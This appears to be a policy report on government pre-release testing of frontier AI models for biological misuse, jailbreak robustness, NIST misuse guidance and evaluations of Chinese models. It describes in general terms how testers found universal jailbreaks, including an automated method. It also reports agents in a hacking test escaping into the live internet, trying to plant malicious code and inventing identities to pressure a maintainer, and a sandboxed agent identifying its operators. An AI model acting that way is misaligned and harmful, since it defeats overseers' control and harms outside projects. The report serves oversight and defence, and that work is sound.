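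US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as they were then called, report that the US centre tested Sonnet's biology capabilities with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research, such as interpreting data or working out why a procedure failed. The centre used 1,166 questions from five of the eight categories and compared the models with PhD-level experts. It tested o1 on the same categories, according to the later technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

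| Subject | Questions | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences, with software tools | 600 | Slightly better than experts | Weaker than experts |
| Planning molecular cloning, with software tools | 33 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Figures in research papers | 181 | Weaker | Weaker |
| Tables in research papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

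On the sequence questions, Sonnet scored well below the experts without software tools and slightly above them with tools. The comparison with tools was fairer, because the experts could use tools too, and more realistic, because ordinary users can get similar software. Testing the model without tools would have missed the only category in which it beat the experts.

The cloning result is much less certain, because there were only 33 questions. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error, a measure of how far the score might vary with a different choice of questions, is about:

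√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 33) = 0.087, or 9 percentage points

It is 2 points for 600 questions. When the centre also asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most common answer, o1 matched the experts. A user could do the same at little cost, so the finding that o1 was weaker than experts depended partly on how many times the testers asked each question.

In the o1 test, the centre rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to supply an answer rather than pick one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had inflated the models' scores. However, many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 when the correct answer was 379.

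Biology experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped the centre test o1. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 performed about as well overall as the comparison models, apart from some extra ability in cryptography. The testers used an early version that struggled to use software tools, and they had to work around its faults. They said a better version might score higher.

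The questions covered ordinary laboratory research, and none tested knowledge of weapons. The centre said it was still unsure how o1's abilities in biology might translate into real-world risk. It called for open-ended questions and for studies in which people do laboratory work with a model's help. The UK institute was already working on both.

The UK institute, which had its own private biosecurity questions, also tested biology, but it published no biology results for either model and shared them only with people it chose. The published biology results came from a general test of research skills. Outsiders can't use these two reports to judge how much either model would have helped someone misuse biology.

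The reports also came out after the models were released, four weeks later for Sonnet and thirteen days later for o1. The developers had heard the initial findings earlier. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its system card for o1, which describes the model and its safety tests, but left out the results.

### More testing, with fewer biology results

The US centre renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, the centre announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through a task force the centre runs. On the same day, the UK institute announced a collaboration with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and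 safeguards.

According to NIST, the US centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that had not yet been released. Readers can't tell from this total how many evaluations took place before release, how many covered biology, or what any of them found. It is good evidence that the centre was busy and that companies were willing to work with it.

For named models, the UK institute has since published more about hacking and behaviour than about biology. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a section on the institute's testing in its assessment of alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend. In November 2025 the institute described its alignment tests of that model, Claude Opus 4.1 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In 2026 it published hacking results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.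 Its list of posts includes no similar post on biology for any of these models.

The institute still tests models on biology, but its Trends Report gives the results without naming the models. This lets the public follow the general trend without telling an attacker which model to use. It also protects the companies from embarrassment. If one developer's new model were much more dangerous than its rivals', readers would be unlikely to know, and they couldn't check whether the developer had responded.

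### Getting past the safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. A "universal" jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. In late 2023 the UK institute and the company Faculty AI tested how hard jailbreaks were to find. People using basic techniques immediately got a model to help with a dual-use task. More sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours, and the institute thought relatively unskilled people could carry them out.

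A year later, the joint test of the upgraded Sonnet gave similar results. The US centre sent the model harmful requests, including some about chemical and biological weapons. When it asked directly, 98% of the replies got the lowest possible score for helpfulness, but with each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5 out of 5. The centre had taken the jailbreaks from the internet or from its British colleagues and hardly changed them. The o1 test didn't examine safeguards, and the institutes received a version without some of the protections that OpenAI was planning for the public one.

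The UK institute's part of the Sonnet test shows how hard it is to tell whether a developer has fixed a weakness. The institute had built a jailbreak for the June version of Sonnet, based on a publicly known technique, and tried it unchanged on the October version. On one set of harmful requests, the share that the model answered at the first attempt fell from 98.7% to 77.8%. But when the institute allowed five attempts, which a real attacker could make just as easily, the October version answered 97.8%.

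Some of that fall may not be due to better defences because, as US AISI and UK AISI explain, an attack designed for one model tends to work less well on another. The other attacks had mixed results. One worked at the first attempt on 25% of requests to the old version and 36% of requests to the new one, while another became less effective. To find out whether a developer has fixed a weakness, testers have to look for a new attack that works on the repaired model and measure how long it takes to find.

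The institute later reported a comparison of this kind, in which an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Finding one took about 40 times as much expert effort on the second system as on the first, according to AISI. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

The companies had clearly made at least some attacks much harder. But biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, so this improvement can't be generalised to all safeguards, and the institute reports large differences between developers and between types of request. It had also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Good safeguards can therefore slow an attacker down a great deal, but a government would be unwise to rely on them to stop everyone.

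It is harder to say how much of the improvement was due to the institute. The institute says it works with developers to strengthen their safeguards, and in September 2025 it described continuing voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. A developer that receives a working attack, with an explanation of why it succeeds, can see where to start repairs. But the companies also employ their own testers and had their own reasons to improve, and the fortyfold figure doesn't separate the institute's contribution from theirs.

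### Why count the hours?

If every system fails a pass-or-fail test of its safeguards, testers can still tell better safeguards from worse ones by how long they take to break. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI suggested that testers consider the time and information needed to build a jailbreak, because this would help show which attackers could build one.

Suppose 100 people want dangerous help from a model, and all are as skilled as the institute's expert. Ninety would give up after an hour, nine after a working day, and one would carry on for months. If a jailbreak takes 15 minutes to find, all 100 succeed. If it takes 40 times as long, or 10 hours, the safeguards stop 99 of them, even though they can still be broken.

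The starting point matters as much as it did for uplift. Forty times ten minutes is less than a day's work, which would discourage a casual user, while forty times ten hours is ten working weeks, which might deter a small group with other options.

The time an expert needs to find an attack in a test does not account for several things that could affect the risk, including how quickly the attack spreads. If one person in 100 finds an attack and posts the method online, the other 99 can copy it in minutes unless the developer notices and blocks it. Watching for known attacks and closing accounts are therefore useful even when they don't increase the time an expert needs.

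Expert hours also stop being a meaningful measure of a safeguard's strength if a machine can do the expert's work. In February 2026 the UK institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A defence that used to take weeks of skilled labour to break may then take mainly computer time, even though the developer has changed nothing.

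A successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily produce good answers. The fortyfold comparison counted how often the model complied, and AISI notes that this doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. In the Sonnet test, the UK institute checked whether its main attack had made the model less capable by testing it on difficult but harmless science questions. The model's score hardly moved, from 60.6% to 60.1%. This makes the test more credible, but it is also a safety concern, because it suggests that the attack left the model's scientific ability largely intact, although the score isn't a direct check of the harmful answers.

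An attacker can also choose another model. If one developer's safeguards take weeks to break, but a rival's model is nearly as capable and its safeguards take an afternoon to break, the attacker needs only an afternoon.

### Where the process is weak

Developers can refuse voluntary testing, and access can also depend on politics, as when the UK institute lost access for 17 days in September 2026. Governments that want guaranteed access would have to require it by law, as the EU has done. Voluntary testing has worked better than a sceptic might have expected in 2023, because most of the leading American developers now have agreements with at least one institute. But the developer whose models most need testing might be the one that refuses, even if most others agree.

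Testers can be short of time even when they have good access to a model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' published reports on chemical and biological testing, notes that pre-release testing is sometimes done under significant time constraints. Both joint reports warn that users will probably find ways to get more out of the models than the testers did. The testers also spent far less on each task than it would have cost to pay a person to do it. In 2026 the UK institute found that an agent's measured ability changed when it was allowed to use more computing.

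These limits matter most when testers find no dangerous capability, because they may have run out of time before finding one. More time wouldn't overturn a finding that a model can do something dangerous. "No better than existing models" is therefore the result to treat most cautiously, and it was roughly the published biology result for both Sonnet and o1.

Haste can also cause simple mistakes. On one set of hacking tasks, the official summary of the o1 test gives the model's score as 36%, while the technical report gives it as 46%. The model would match the best comparison model at 46% but fall behind it at 36%.

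The UK institute has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release. This would give it weeks more for testing, but it would have to show that the proxy was similar enough. The o1 test, which used an early version with faulty tool use, shows that this could be difficult.

The results are also only advice. US AISI and UK AISI shared their findings with Anthropic before the release, according to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They could routinely get around the safeguards they tested, and Anthropic released the model anyway. This was defensible, since other companies' models had the same weakness and Sonnet performed below the experts in three of the five biology categories. But there was no published rule for how bad the results would have had to be for Anthropic to wait.

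The UK institute wants to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger particular precautions, and to decide in advance which test results show that a model has crossed one. In late 2024 it had only begun this work. Without thresholds, a developer with a launch date approaching can always argue that a worrying result isn't serious enough to require precautions, and the institute has no agreed standard to cite in response.

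Testing can also make the institute a target for theft, because it may hold valuable company secrets, a model with its safeguards off and a collection of dangerous questions. It limits access to staff who need it and gives each company and each test a code name. It also wants developers to promise not to record its tests, so that the questions aren't used to train a later model.

Models have become harder to contain. Realistic tests often give a model software tools, and sometimes internet access, because real users will do the same. In April 2026 the UK institute reported that, despite precautions, an AI agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators.

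A more serious failure followed in a hacking test on 28 July. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents acted without permission on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In some cases they tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute disclosed the incident in August, accepted that its test design was partly to blame and planned to monitor future tests as they ran. On 1 October it reported that it had tightened its security but still had work to do.

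## How the US centre produces guidance on biological misuse

Government testers see only some models, and only for a few weeks, so developers do most of the testing themselves. The US centre tries to improve that work by publishing voluntary guidance on how to find, measure and reduce the risk of misuse. On biology, it has published two drafts of a long guide and a list of questions about AI models built for chemistry and biology. It doesn't appear to have finished the guide or published guidance based on the answers.

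The centre often starts by publishing a request for information, a public notice with questions that anyone can answer. It also holds workshops and consults a consortium of outside organisations. Staff then write a draft, publish it for comment and revise it. The guidance is voluntary, but companies are more likely to follow it if they find it practical, which is one reason to consult them before drafting.

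### Two drafts and no final text

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to write guidelines for developers of "dual-use foundation models". His order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's first example was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

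NIST asked for ideas before drafting its guidance. IAPS (2024), a think tank, advised it to focus on the outcomes it wanted rather than on specific techniques, and to recommend that outside testers get enough access and independence. NIST published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), that July as AI 800-1. In it, NIST advised developers to anticipate misuse, guard against theft of the model, measure the risk, address it before release and report regularly on how they were doing so, according to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024).

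More than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society commented on the draft. *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, praised the draft but asked NIST to separate predictable risks from those that depend on how people use a model, cover networks of AI systems, and add a way to report misuse after release.

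NIST published a second draft in January 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the main changes included new appendices on measuring misuse risk, chemical and biological misuse, and hacking. Staff also adapted the advice for developers of open models and wrote new material for other businesses, such as cloud providers and app stores. On ITIF's point about reporting, the new draft suggests that members of the public report misuse to law enforcement, incident databases and the companies involved.

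NIST also put more weight on "marginal risk", the extra risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. This is a sensible measure, but NIST includes existing AI models among the tools to compare with, which can hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by a tenth compared with the last one. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance has risen by a factor of:

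1.1¹⁰ = 2.6

A developer could catch this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

Groups with different aims said that NIST had listened to them. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stronger safety rules, welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback. Lobbyists like to claim influence, but this is some evidence that NIST didn't simply adopt one side's position.

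The second round of comments was also favourable. CDT (2025), a civil liberties group that belongs to the consortium, called the new draft "a marked improvement". In its *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) supported the draft but wanted the centre to describe the risks of specialised biological design tools better.

Comments closed on 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*, a log of policy changes, lists the processing of those comments as the latest step, and a March 2026 update to Werner's article still describes only the two drafts. Biden's successor has revoked the order on which the project was based.

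### What the guide says about biology

The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) sets seven objectives for developers. They should identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, add safeguards before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose what they have done. For each objective, NIST lists practices and the records that would show whether a developer had followed them.

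Most of the advice is mild, and companies may meet the objectives in whatever way they "deem appropriate". The firmest recommendation covers models that are safe only as long as nobody steals them. NIST advises developers to build such a model only once they judge the risk of theft to be low enough, and to adjust or halt the work if that risk rises.

The 16-page appendix on chemistry and biology starts with threat profiles, which describe who might attack, what they might attempt and what obstacles they face. NIST suggests three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group, a person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It divides the obstacles into technical (such as missing knowledge and skill), operational (such as the need for money and equipment) and motivational.

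Motivational obstacles are easy to overlook. Someone who thinks a biological attack is too difficult won't try, but a model that makes the work look manageable could change their mind, even if its advice is mediocre. Uplift studies can't detect this effect because the organisers choose the task and recruit people to attempt it.

Companies then rank the scenarios by how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do, and how likely it is to help the attacker overcome a particular obstacle. Novices can matter more than experts in this ranking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 40% to 44% for each of five skilled groups, and from 0.1% to 0.5% for each of 200 novices.

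Skilled groups: 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 extra successes

Novices: 200 × 0.004 = 0.8 extra successes

The novices account for four times as much added risk, although nearly all of them still fail. This estimate depends heavily on the number of would-be attackers, which no company knows. NIST acknowledges that there have been too few chemical and biological attacks to estimate the baseline risk well, and wants government agencies to supply the threat profiles. But it leaves to "future work" how government and company assessments should fit together, so a developer following the appendix alone would have to guess some of the most important figures.

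NIST's advice on testing is more practical. Like the UK institute, it recommends starting with automated tests that need few resources, then moving to more intensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. It also says a harmless substitute for a dangerous task should be at least as easy as the real one, because a developer can learn very little from a team's failure at a harder task.

### Models built for biology

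AI 800-1 deals with general-purpose models and leaves out many smaller, specialised ones. The centre began to look at those on 4 October 2024, when it published a request for information, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). Its scope included models trained on chemical or biological data, tools for designing proteins and other molecules, and automated laboratories. FedScoop's *NIST narrows in on risks related to chem-bio AI models* reports that the centre was particularly interested in benchmarks, evaluation tools and ways to reduce the security risks.

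Chatbots and biological design tools need different tests. An expert can mark a chatbot's answers, but a design tool produces a molecule or a genetic sequence. Testing whether a harmful design works could require making it, which no responsible tester would do.

In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a mid-2025 commentary for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Melissa Hopkins argues that chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could carry out an attack, while some biological models could also make the worst possible attack more harmful. She adds that this distinction is fading as chatbots learn to operate biological models. The models also have large benefits, and *RFI Response* (Batalis and Venkatram, 2024), from Georgetown University, points to exciting possibilities for medical research.

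The centre accepted responses until 3 December 2024, only six weeks before it published the second draft of AI 800-1. In that draft, NIST calls specialised models an important potential source of risk but says testing them usually requires other methods. EBRC was still asking for more on them the following March. That summer, Hopkins urged the centre to work out which biological models it should offer to test. She expected very few, and named Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on genetic data, as the largest. The request had brought in expert advice, but developers of these models were still waiting for guidance.

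### The consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and says its work began in January 2024. More than 200 organisations had joined by that February. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise, data, models or facilities. Membership is open to organisations, including foreign ones, but not to individuals.

Companies are heavily represented. Of the 16 members that NIST lists under the letters A and B, nine are companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, and two are industry associations. The others include a medical college and several non-profit groups. This is a small sample, and the number of members doesn't measure influence, but a large company can spare more staff for meetings than a small charity can.

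NIST says in AI 800-1 that developers have the most insight into how their models work and what they can do, which is the usual argument for involving them. This is a good reason to include them but a weaker reason to let them dominate discussions of biology, since government agencies know more about likely attackers and universities have much of the laboratory expertise. A researcher could test for undue influence by developers by comparing the public comments on AI 800-1 with the changes NIST made.

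It is hard to tell what the consortium has achieved on biology. It had a task group on chemical and biological security in its first phase, and the Johns Hopkins centre took part in a consortium meeting at the end of 2024. The group needed restarting by the time NIST reorganised the consortium in May 2026. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026) says activities should "resume in earnest" in August.

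The reorganised consortium began with six task groups. Several must deliver a specific product, such as draft standards, a tool kit or templates for documenting models. The biology group is to "share insights" on new ways of measuring and testing AI. That could be valuable, particularly if members can discuss results they wouldn't publish, but outsiders will struggle to judge it because NIST gives the full list of activities and outcomes only to members. Members must also use NIST-approved wording when they describe their involvement in public.

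NIST also dropped "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026, making it the NIST AI Consortium. The National (2026) reports that NIST wanted the name to reflect broader goals, including innovation and adoption. By October it had become the NIST SI Consortium, because a presidential order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Biology remained a subject after both changes, which suggests that the government still considers it a security problem.

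### TRAINS and the AI Action Plan

Agencies outside NIST hold much of the government's knowledge about biological weapons. In November 2024 the centre set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force to bring in experts from the defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies. The task force lets the centre test models against classified knowledge, and could supply the threat profiles that companies lack. It has published little, so its effect on the guidance is unclear.

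The Trump administration kept biosecurity among the centre's duties. According to Hopkins, the White House directed the centre in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones, and to keep those evaluations up to date with help from security agencies and research institutions. It also directed the centre to hold at least two meetings a year where agencies and researchers can compare methods.

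The plan also covers synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies. Many of these companies check the requested sequence and the customer before they fill an order. This screening could stop an attacker no matter which AI model they had used. NIST has worked on the technical side since early 2024, when it agreed with EBRC to develop screening standards and tools.

Under the Action Plan, institutions that receive federal research money must buy from companies that screen properly, and the government is to enforce this rather than rely on promises. It can enforce the requirement because it funds the research, but it has no such leverage over most AI developers. An executive order had set a deadline of 1 August 2025 for updated screening rules.

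A supplier sees only its own orders, so the plan also directs the White House science office to develop a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Hopkins suggests that NIST appoint an independent body to run the database so that suppliers can't see one another's orders. She thinks Congress would probably have to fund it.

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that better enforcement won't be enough. Many checks rely on official lists. Even with export controls included, these contain only about 150 regulated agents and toxins, and they can't include an organism that nobody has made yet. CSIS therefore wants screening to consider what a sequence might do, as well as whether it matches a known threat. It accepts that designing such organisms is considerably beyond current AI, so the proposal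 is preparation for a future problem.

### Which risks to test first

Hopkins advises the centre to decide first which disasters it most wants to prevent, with pandemics at the top. It would then work out which AI capabilities could contribute to them, and only after that design tests for those capabilities. The alternative is to run dozens of expensive tests for every kind of biological harm, which she says the leading companies are largely doing already.

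Her advice is in tension with the AI 800-1 appendix, which covers chemical attacks and diseases that don't spread between people, and describes question sets on a broad range of topics. A centre that looked only for pandemic risks could miss a model that made smaller attacks much easier. The centre could do both by using automated questions for the full range of topics and saving laboratory studies for the worst outcomes.

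CSIS argues for funding NIST and the centre. It says that they do unique work on AI and biosecurity, that the Action Plan depends on them, and that proposed budget cuts would threaten government expertise and industry contacts that would be hard to replace. It calls the overall policy low-cost and high-return. A pandemic would cost so much that even a small reduction in its probability could justify the centre's budget, but CSIS mostly argues from the size of the threat and the centre's responsibilities. Its case would be stronger if it could point to a company or laboratory that the centre's guidance had made safer.

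### Incident guidance in five months

Outside biology, the centre has shown that it can finish a document quickly. On 16 October 2026, it published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices cover AI agents that break out of their limits during training or testing, as agents did in the UK institute's hacking test that July.

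The work began with a 14 May workshop attended by more than 400 people, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Members of a new consortium group, Task Group 8, then gave feedback on the practices, ExecutiveGov reports. This is the clearest public example of the consortium contributing to finished guidance.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. National Law Review sets out the recommended practices by stage. Before starting, operators should give agents only the access they need, assume the agents will find any gaps, and get senior leaders to accept the remaining risk. During a run, they should monitor the agents and protect the monitoring from interference. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence,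 shut down the affected agents, and restart only after checking that the new controls would have caught the problem. They should also tell the people affected. Where the law doesn't already require them to report to the government, they are invited to do so.

| | Misuse guide (AI 800-1) | Chemical and biological models | Agent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside input | Early request for ideas, two rounds of comments | Request for information | Workshop, consortium task group |
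| First public text | Draft, July 2024 | Questions, October 2024 | Finished practices, October 2026 |
| Latest known result | Second draft, January 2025 | No guidance apparent | Ten practices in force as voluntary advice |

The agencies had a narrower subject and a more visible problem. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 cases that four companies disclosed between July and October 2026. Biological misuse has produced no comparable series of public incidents, so there is less pressure to finish the guidance and less experience to learn from.

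The agencies may also have saved time by skipping a public draft, since accounts of the process mention none. In the TechRadar article, an executive at a security company complains that the practices neglect the outside organisations that agents have broken into. This is only partly fair, because one of the practices is to notify those organisations. But he also objects that the definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions. A public comment period would have been a good time to debate that exclusion.

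### Have developers adopted it?

There is little public evidence that any developer has changed how it handles biological risk because of the centre's guidance. The best-documented decisions of 2025 followed the companies' own rules. According to CSIS, OpenAI applied stricter biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent under its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic moved to a higher level of its security framework for Claude Opus 4.

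Companies that commented on AI 800-1 had to read it, and their safety staff may have borrowed from it without saying so. But large developers were already testing for biological misuse and trying to break their own safeguards, so a company whose practices match the guide may never have used it. Smaller developers probably have the most to gain from the guide because they can't afford their own biosecurity teams.

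Courts can also give voluntary guidance legal weight. A National Law Review article, whose lead author belongs to one of the consortium's task forces, predicts that the October practices will become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A finished guide on biological misuse could be used in the same way. A company being sued could much more easily dismiss a draft that NIST had not revised since January 2025.

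## The US centre's independence and capacity since 2025

Since Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, the US centre has been renamed twice and has lost three directors. Its budget is still small, and by November 2026 it had stopped publishing assessments of models. Former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

### A new name and a new mission

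The institute could have lost almost all its staff in the new administration's first days, when the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing employees on probation. That group includes most employees hired recently and virtually all of the institute's staff. The office later clarified that it wasn't telling agencies to do this, and the danger passed, according to Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay that argued for keeping the institute and giving it more money. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, as CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* reported.

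On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre stayed within NIST and became industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research, according to NIST (2025). It still covered biosecurity, along with hacking and chemical weapons. Much of its other work concerned foreign rivals, including checking their models for backdoors and tracking how widely people used them. It was also to resist foreign regulation that the administration thought burdensome to American companies.

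In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, argued that the centre was turning away from universities and civil society and towards industry. MacKenzie was closer to the truth on biosecurity, since the centre kept its testing role and its duty to look for biological risks. Oduro's complaint is stronger on subjects such as discrimination, which she says NIST had often addressed inadequately even before the change.

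The centre's technical work continued. By May 2026, NIST listed papers on the statistics of model testing and on monitoring models after release. It also listed an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI models during procurement.

In September 2026 Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", and by the end of the month NIST had retitled its AI page to match. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This time little else changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a mission that closely follows the 2025 version and still lists biosecurity among the "demonstrable risks" that the centre should test for.

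### Money and staff

The centre's own appropriation for fiscal 2026 is $10 million. The $55 million that people also quote is for all of NIST's AI work, including programmes in other parts of NIST, such as its Information Technology Laboratory.

The centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the centre to grow, therefore estimates the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

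Headcounts are harder to find. The centre had about a dozen staff in 2024, and its later funding gives a rough idea of how many it could afford. IFP costs each employee at about $350,000 a year, adds 10% for overheads, and then adds 18% of that total for contracts and computing:

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = about $454,000

| Funding | Amount | Staff it could pay for at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, appropriation and loan | $15 million | 33 |
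| Fiscal 2027, president's request | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's proposal for a fully equipped centre | $84 million | 185 |

Staff on loan from other agencies would add to these numbers. The centre had six technical teams in April 2026, including one for chemistry and biology, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*. If it could afford 33 people, each team would have five or six, even with no managers or support staff. A team that size could run question sets on new models but would struggle to organise a trial like the eight-week laboratory one that Hong and colleagues ran.

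The centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (8 November 2026). That puts the UK budget at about $80 million, a little over five times the US total including the loan.

IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK as a share of total government spending. This looks too high. US government spending is only about four times the UK's, so if the UK institute costs $80 million, the equivalent would be closer to something over $300 million.

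### What the centre found about Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. All the model assessments it has publicly listed since its first renaming are of such models, with American models included for comparison.

In September 2025 the centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on it were also 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The centre found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings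 and Risks* quotes Lutnick's conclusion that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results show security problems, but they don't establish that every use of a foreign model is dangerous.

That November the centre evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and judged it the most capable model from China at the time of its release.

In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates the model's ability and the task's difficulty. On its scale, a lead of 200 points means three times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800:

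3^(460 ÷ 200) = 12.5 times the odds

On a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so the centre concluded that DeepSeek was eight months behind.

Results varied widely around this average. DeepSeek scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a private test of software engineering. On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, it was only about two months behind the leaders.

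The centre's result is more credible because its staff committed to their set of tests in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It is also more credible because they reported that DeepSeek was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, which an official who only wanted good news for American companies might have left out.

Biology was a small part of this work:

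| Published | Model | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | No biological misuse result among the key findings |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Some general science questions, no misuse test |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Whether the model answers sensitive questions |
| Summer 2026 | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, jointly with the UK | None, as the assessment covered hacking |

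The centre tested GLM-5.2 on a private set of sensitive biological questions. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered them more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models tested. The centre didn't check whether the answers were correct.

Refusals also matter less for an open-weight model like GLM-5.2 because, as the centre acknowledges, people who run it on their own computers can remove them. The published assessment doesn't show how much the model could help with biological misuse once its refusals are removed.

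It would also be useful to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones in biology. Governments could use the lag to estimate how long they have, once an American model gains a dangerous ability, before anyone can download a Chinese model with the same ability. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an American model released six months earlier, but in hacking it matched one released only four months earlier. The centre has published no such estimate for biological misuse, and it would be unsafe to assume that the lag there is six or eight months.

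The findings on Kimi K3 attracted the most political attention. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Its release started a new argument about whether to restrict Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes alarm among national security officials, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that people should use excellent open models wherever they come from. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, cited the joint evaluation in a letter to Lutnick. By then the centre's work was informing the debate, but there is no public sign that it had determined a decision.

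### A director for four days

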